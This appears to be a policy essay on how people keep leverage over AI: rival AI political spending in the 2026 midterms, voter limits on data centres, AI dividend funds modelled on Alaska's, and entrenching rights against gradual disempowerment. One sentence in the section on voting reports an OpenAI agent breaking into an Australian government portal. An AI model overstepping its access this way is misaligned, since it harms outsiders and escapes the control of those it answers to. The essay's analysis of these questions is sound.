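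Two networks dominated political spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors. Anthropic backs the rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups that favoured more safeguards or opposed the industry outspent Leading the Future's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

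The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious opponent of regulation by defeating Bores. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the only race by then in which both sides had fought over the same seat.

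OpenAI and Anthropic had only an indirect role in financing the opposing sides. The Brockmans gave their own money, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a linked non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it be used to influence a candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). That money could still strengthen the network by funding its public education work. Because executives and investors at rival developers supported opposing camps, voters heard better-funded arguments for regulation than they would have heard from a united industry. But wealthy donors chose which arguments to fund and could stop funding them whenever their interests changed.

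In November, voters rejected most of the industry-backed candidates in close races. The most that Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported also lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

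Those defeats probably overstate how much voters turned against AI money in particular. Chow (2026) notes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost anyway. The defeats also understate the industry's influence, because much of its money went to safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Donating to a near-certain winner can hardly affect the result, but the winner may be more receptive to the donor afterwards.

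### What voters achieved on AI

Voters had the clearest effect where they could decide on data centres directly. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them. Nine of these 40 results were advisory.

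Some of the measures gave residents continuing control. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. The developer of such a project will have to persuade the people who would live next to it as well as the council.

Larger restrictions may follow. Gina Hinojosa, the newly elected governor of Texas, has promised to stop approving data centres until the legislature passes protections for residents. Kump cites an estimate that about 40% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States is in states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction. These are still promises, and several governors will need their legislatures' cooperation to keep them.

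Voting does not fully protect outsiders, because AI products can affect people who cannot vote where the developer is based. The Australians whose government portal an OpenAI agent broke into have no vote in California or Washington, although they can elect a government that regulates what OpenAI sells in Australia. A vote for a candidate also combines many issues, so someone who wants stricter AI rules may prefer one candidate on AI and another on health care or taxes. This helps explain why voters had their clearest success on ballots about a single building or zoning rule.

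A person doesn't need a job to vote, so the leverage from voting could survive automation better than the leverage from strikes. Retired people seldom threaten an employer's output, yet politicians in many democracies hesitate to cut pensions because so many retired people vote. But those governments still depend on other people's work and taxes. A government that no longer needed either, as in the oil-state comparison, could more safely ignore an election result.

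### How a public fund would share AI profits

Ownership could give people an income from AI even if nobody wanted to hire them. Alaska has used this approach with oil since 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral income goes into the fund, which invests it in shares, bonds and property. The state can spend the investment returns but not the money paid in. Almost every resident, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend since 1982. It was $1,000 in the first year and has sometimes exceeded $2,000.

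Several American politicians and executives want something similar for AI. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a national fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock. They also discuss Sam Altman's proposed American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI companies. OpenAI revived that proposal in a recent policy paper. Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority, so a fund might be easier to create than a safety law that needs 60 votes in the Senate.

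A calculation shows why the size of the fund matters. Suppose AI companies are worth $5 trillion and hand over a tenth of their shares. These figures are illustrative and do not come from either proposal.

1. The fund starts with $500 billion.
2. If it pays out 4% a year, it distributes $20 billion.
3. Divided among 340 million Americans, that is about $59 each.

If the shares became ten times as valuable, the dividend would be about $590. To pay everyone $10,000 a year, the fund would need $85 trillion, or 170 times its starting value. Alaska can pay more because its fund holds over $100,000 per resident, compared with less than $1,500 in this example.

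Competition among developers would shrink the dividend. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, competition leaves each of the four AI companies with only $100 billion a year in profit. A tenth of their combined profits would be $40 billion, or about $118 per American at today's population. People would also benefit from low prices, but less if they have lost their wages and can afford little. A tax on the companies' sales would raise more money than taking a share of their profits, although customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices.

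### Why a dividend does not give people a say

Receiving money from an industry doesn't by itself give people influence over it. An Alaskan who dislikes an oil company's conduct can't put pressure on it by returning her dividend. The dividend may even make her more reluctant to support restrictions, because less oil production eventually means less money for the fund that pays it. Similarly, if Americans relied on AI dividends, a two-year delay for safety testing would cut the income of the people it was meant to protect.

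Shares can carry votes, so a public fund could also give people some control. If it owned a tenth of a developer's ordinary shares, it could propose safety rules at shareholder meetings and vote against directors who ignored them. But a tenth of the shares would rarely be enough to win a vote, especially at technology companies whose founders hold special shares with extra votes. Congress would have to decide who casts the public's votes, and officials appointed by the president might represent the president's interests more than those of a woman harmed by a fake image.

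A fund that owned part of every leading developer would have less reason to encourage a race than an investor in only one. It would gain little when one of its companies took customers from another, and it would lose if a disaster ruined them all. To discourage a race, it would need enough votes to influence several companies, and antitrust authorities might object if it used those votes to reduce competition.

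Public revenue can also support influence by paying for inspectors and auditors, and Faivre and Cen suggest spending some of the money from AI taxes this way. Someone who never buys an AI product would probably get more protection from a well-paid inspector than from an extra $59 a year. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that taxes are a poor remedy for some harms, including discrimination and the loss of privacy, because paying the government doesn't restore the victim's rights.

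If AI did most of the work, ownership could become a more important source of income while people's other leverage declined. A fund can pay beneficiaries who don't have jobs, but it depends on continued payments from companies or the state, and people with no other leverage would have trouble making them pay.

### Whether rights fixed early would last

The other sources of influence also depend on a state that still answers to its people. Courts enforce a union's contract, planning law lets a town refuse a permit, officials count the votes, and legislators control a public fund. If gradual disempowerment weakened that accountability, the government could take away people's remaining leverage by changing a few laws or not enforcing them.

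One reply is that people could secure important rights now, while governments still need their citizens, and make those rights hard to remove. Alaska's experience supports this reply in part. The state constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, so no governor or legislature can spend it unless voters first amend the constitution. A payment that almost everyone receives also creates a large group of people who will defend it. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's investment returns on state government.

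The dividend itself was less secure, because only an ordinary law set its amount. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court ruled the following year that he had the power to do it. Alaskans lost half of that year's dividend even though they still had jobs and votes, and their government needed both.

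The difference between the principal and the dividend suggests that a right lasts longer when more people have to agree to remove it. A single state law, which passed the state senate by 32 votes to 1, took away West Virginia towns' say over certified data centres. A constitutional right to approve large projects would have been harder to override. The drawback of making rights permanent is that mistakes become permanent too, so a badly designed rule about AI could be difficult to correct after the technology had changed.

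Even a constitution needs people willing to enforce it. Judges can order a government to pay a dividend or respect a vote, but officials, police officers and soldiers have to carry out the order or refuse to help the government defy it. A law passed early to keep people in some of those jobs would therefore also protect other rights. It would be more useful than a promise of income alone, because it would keep the state partly dependent on people instead of only compensating them for the loss of that dependence.
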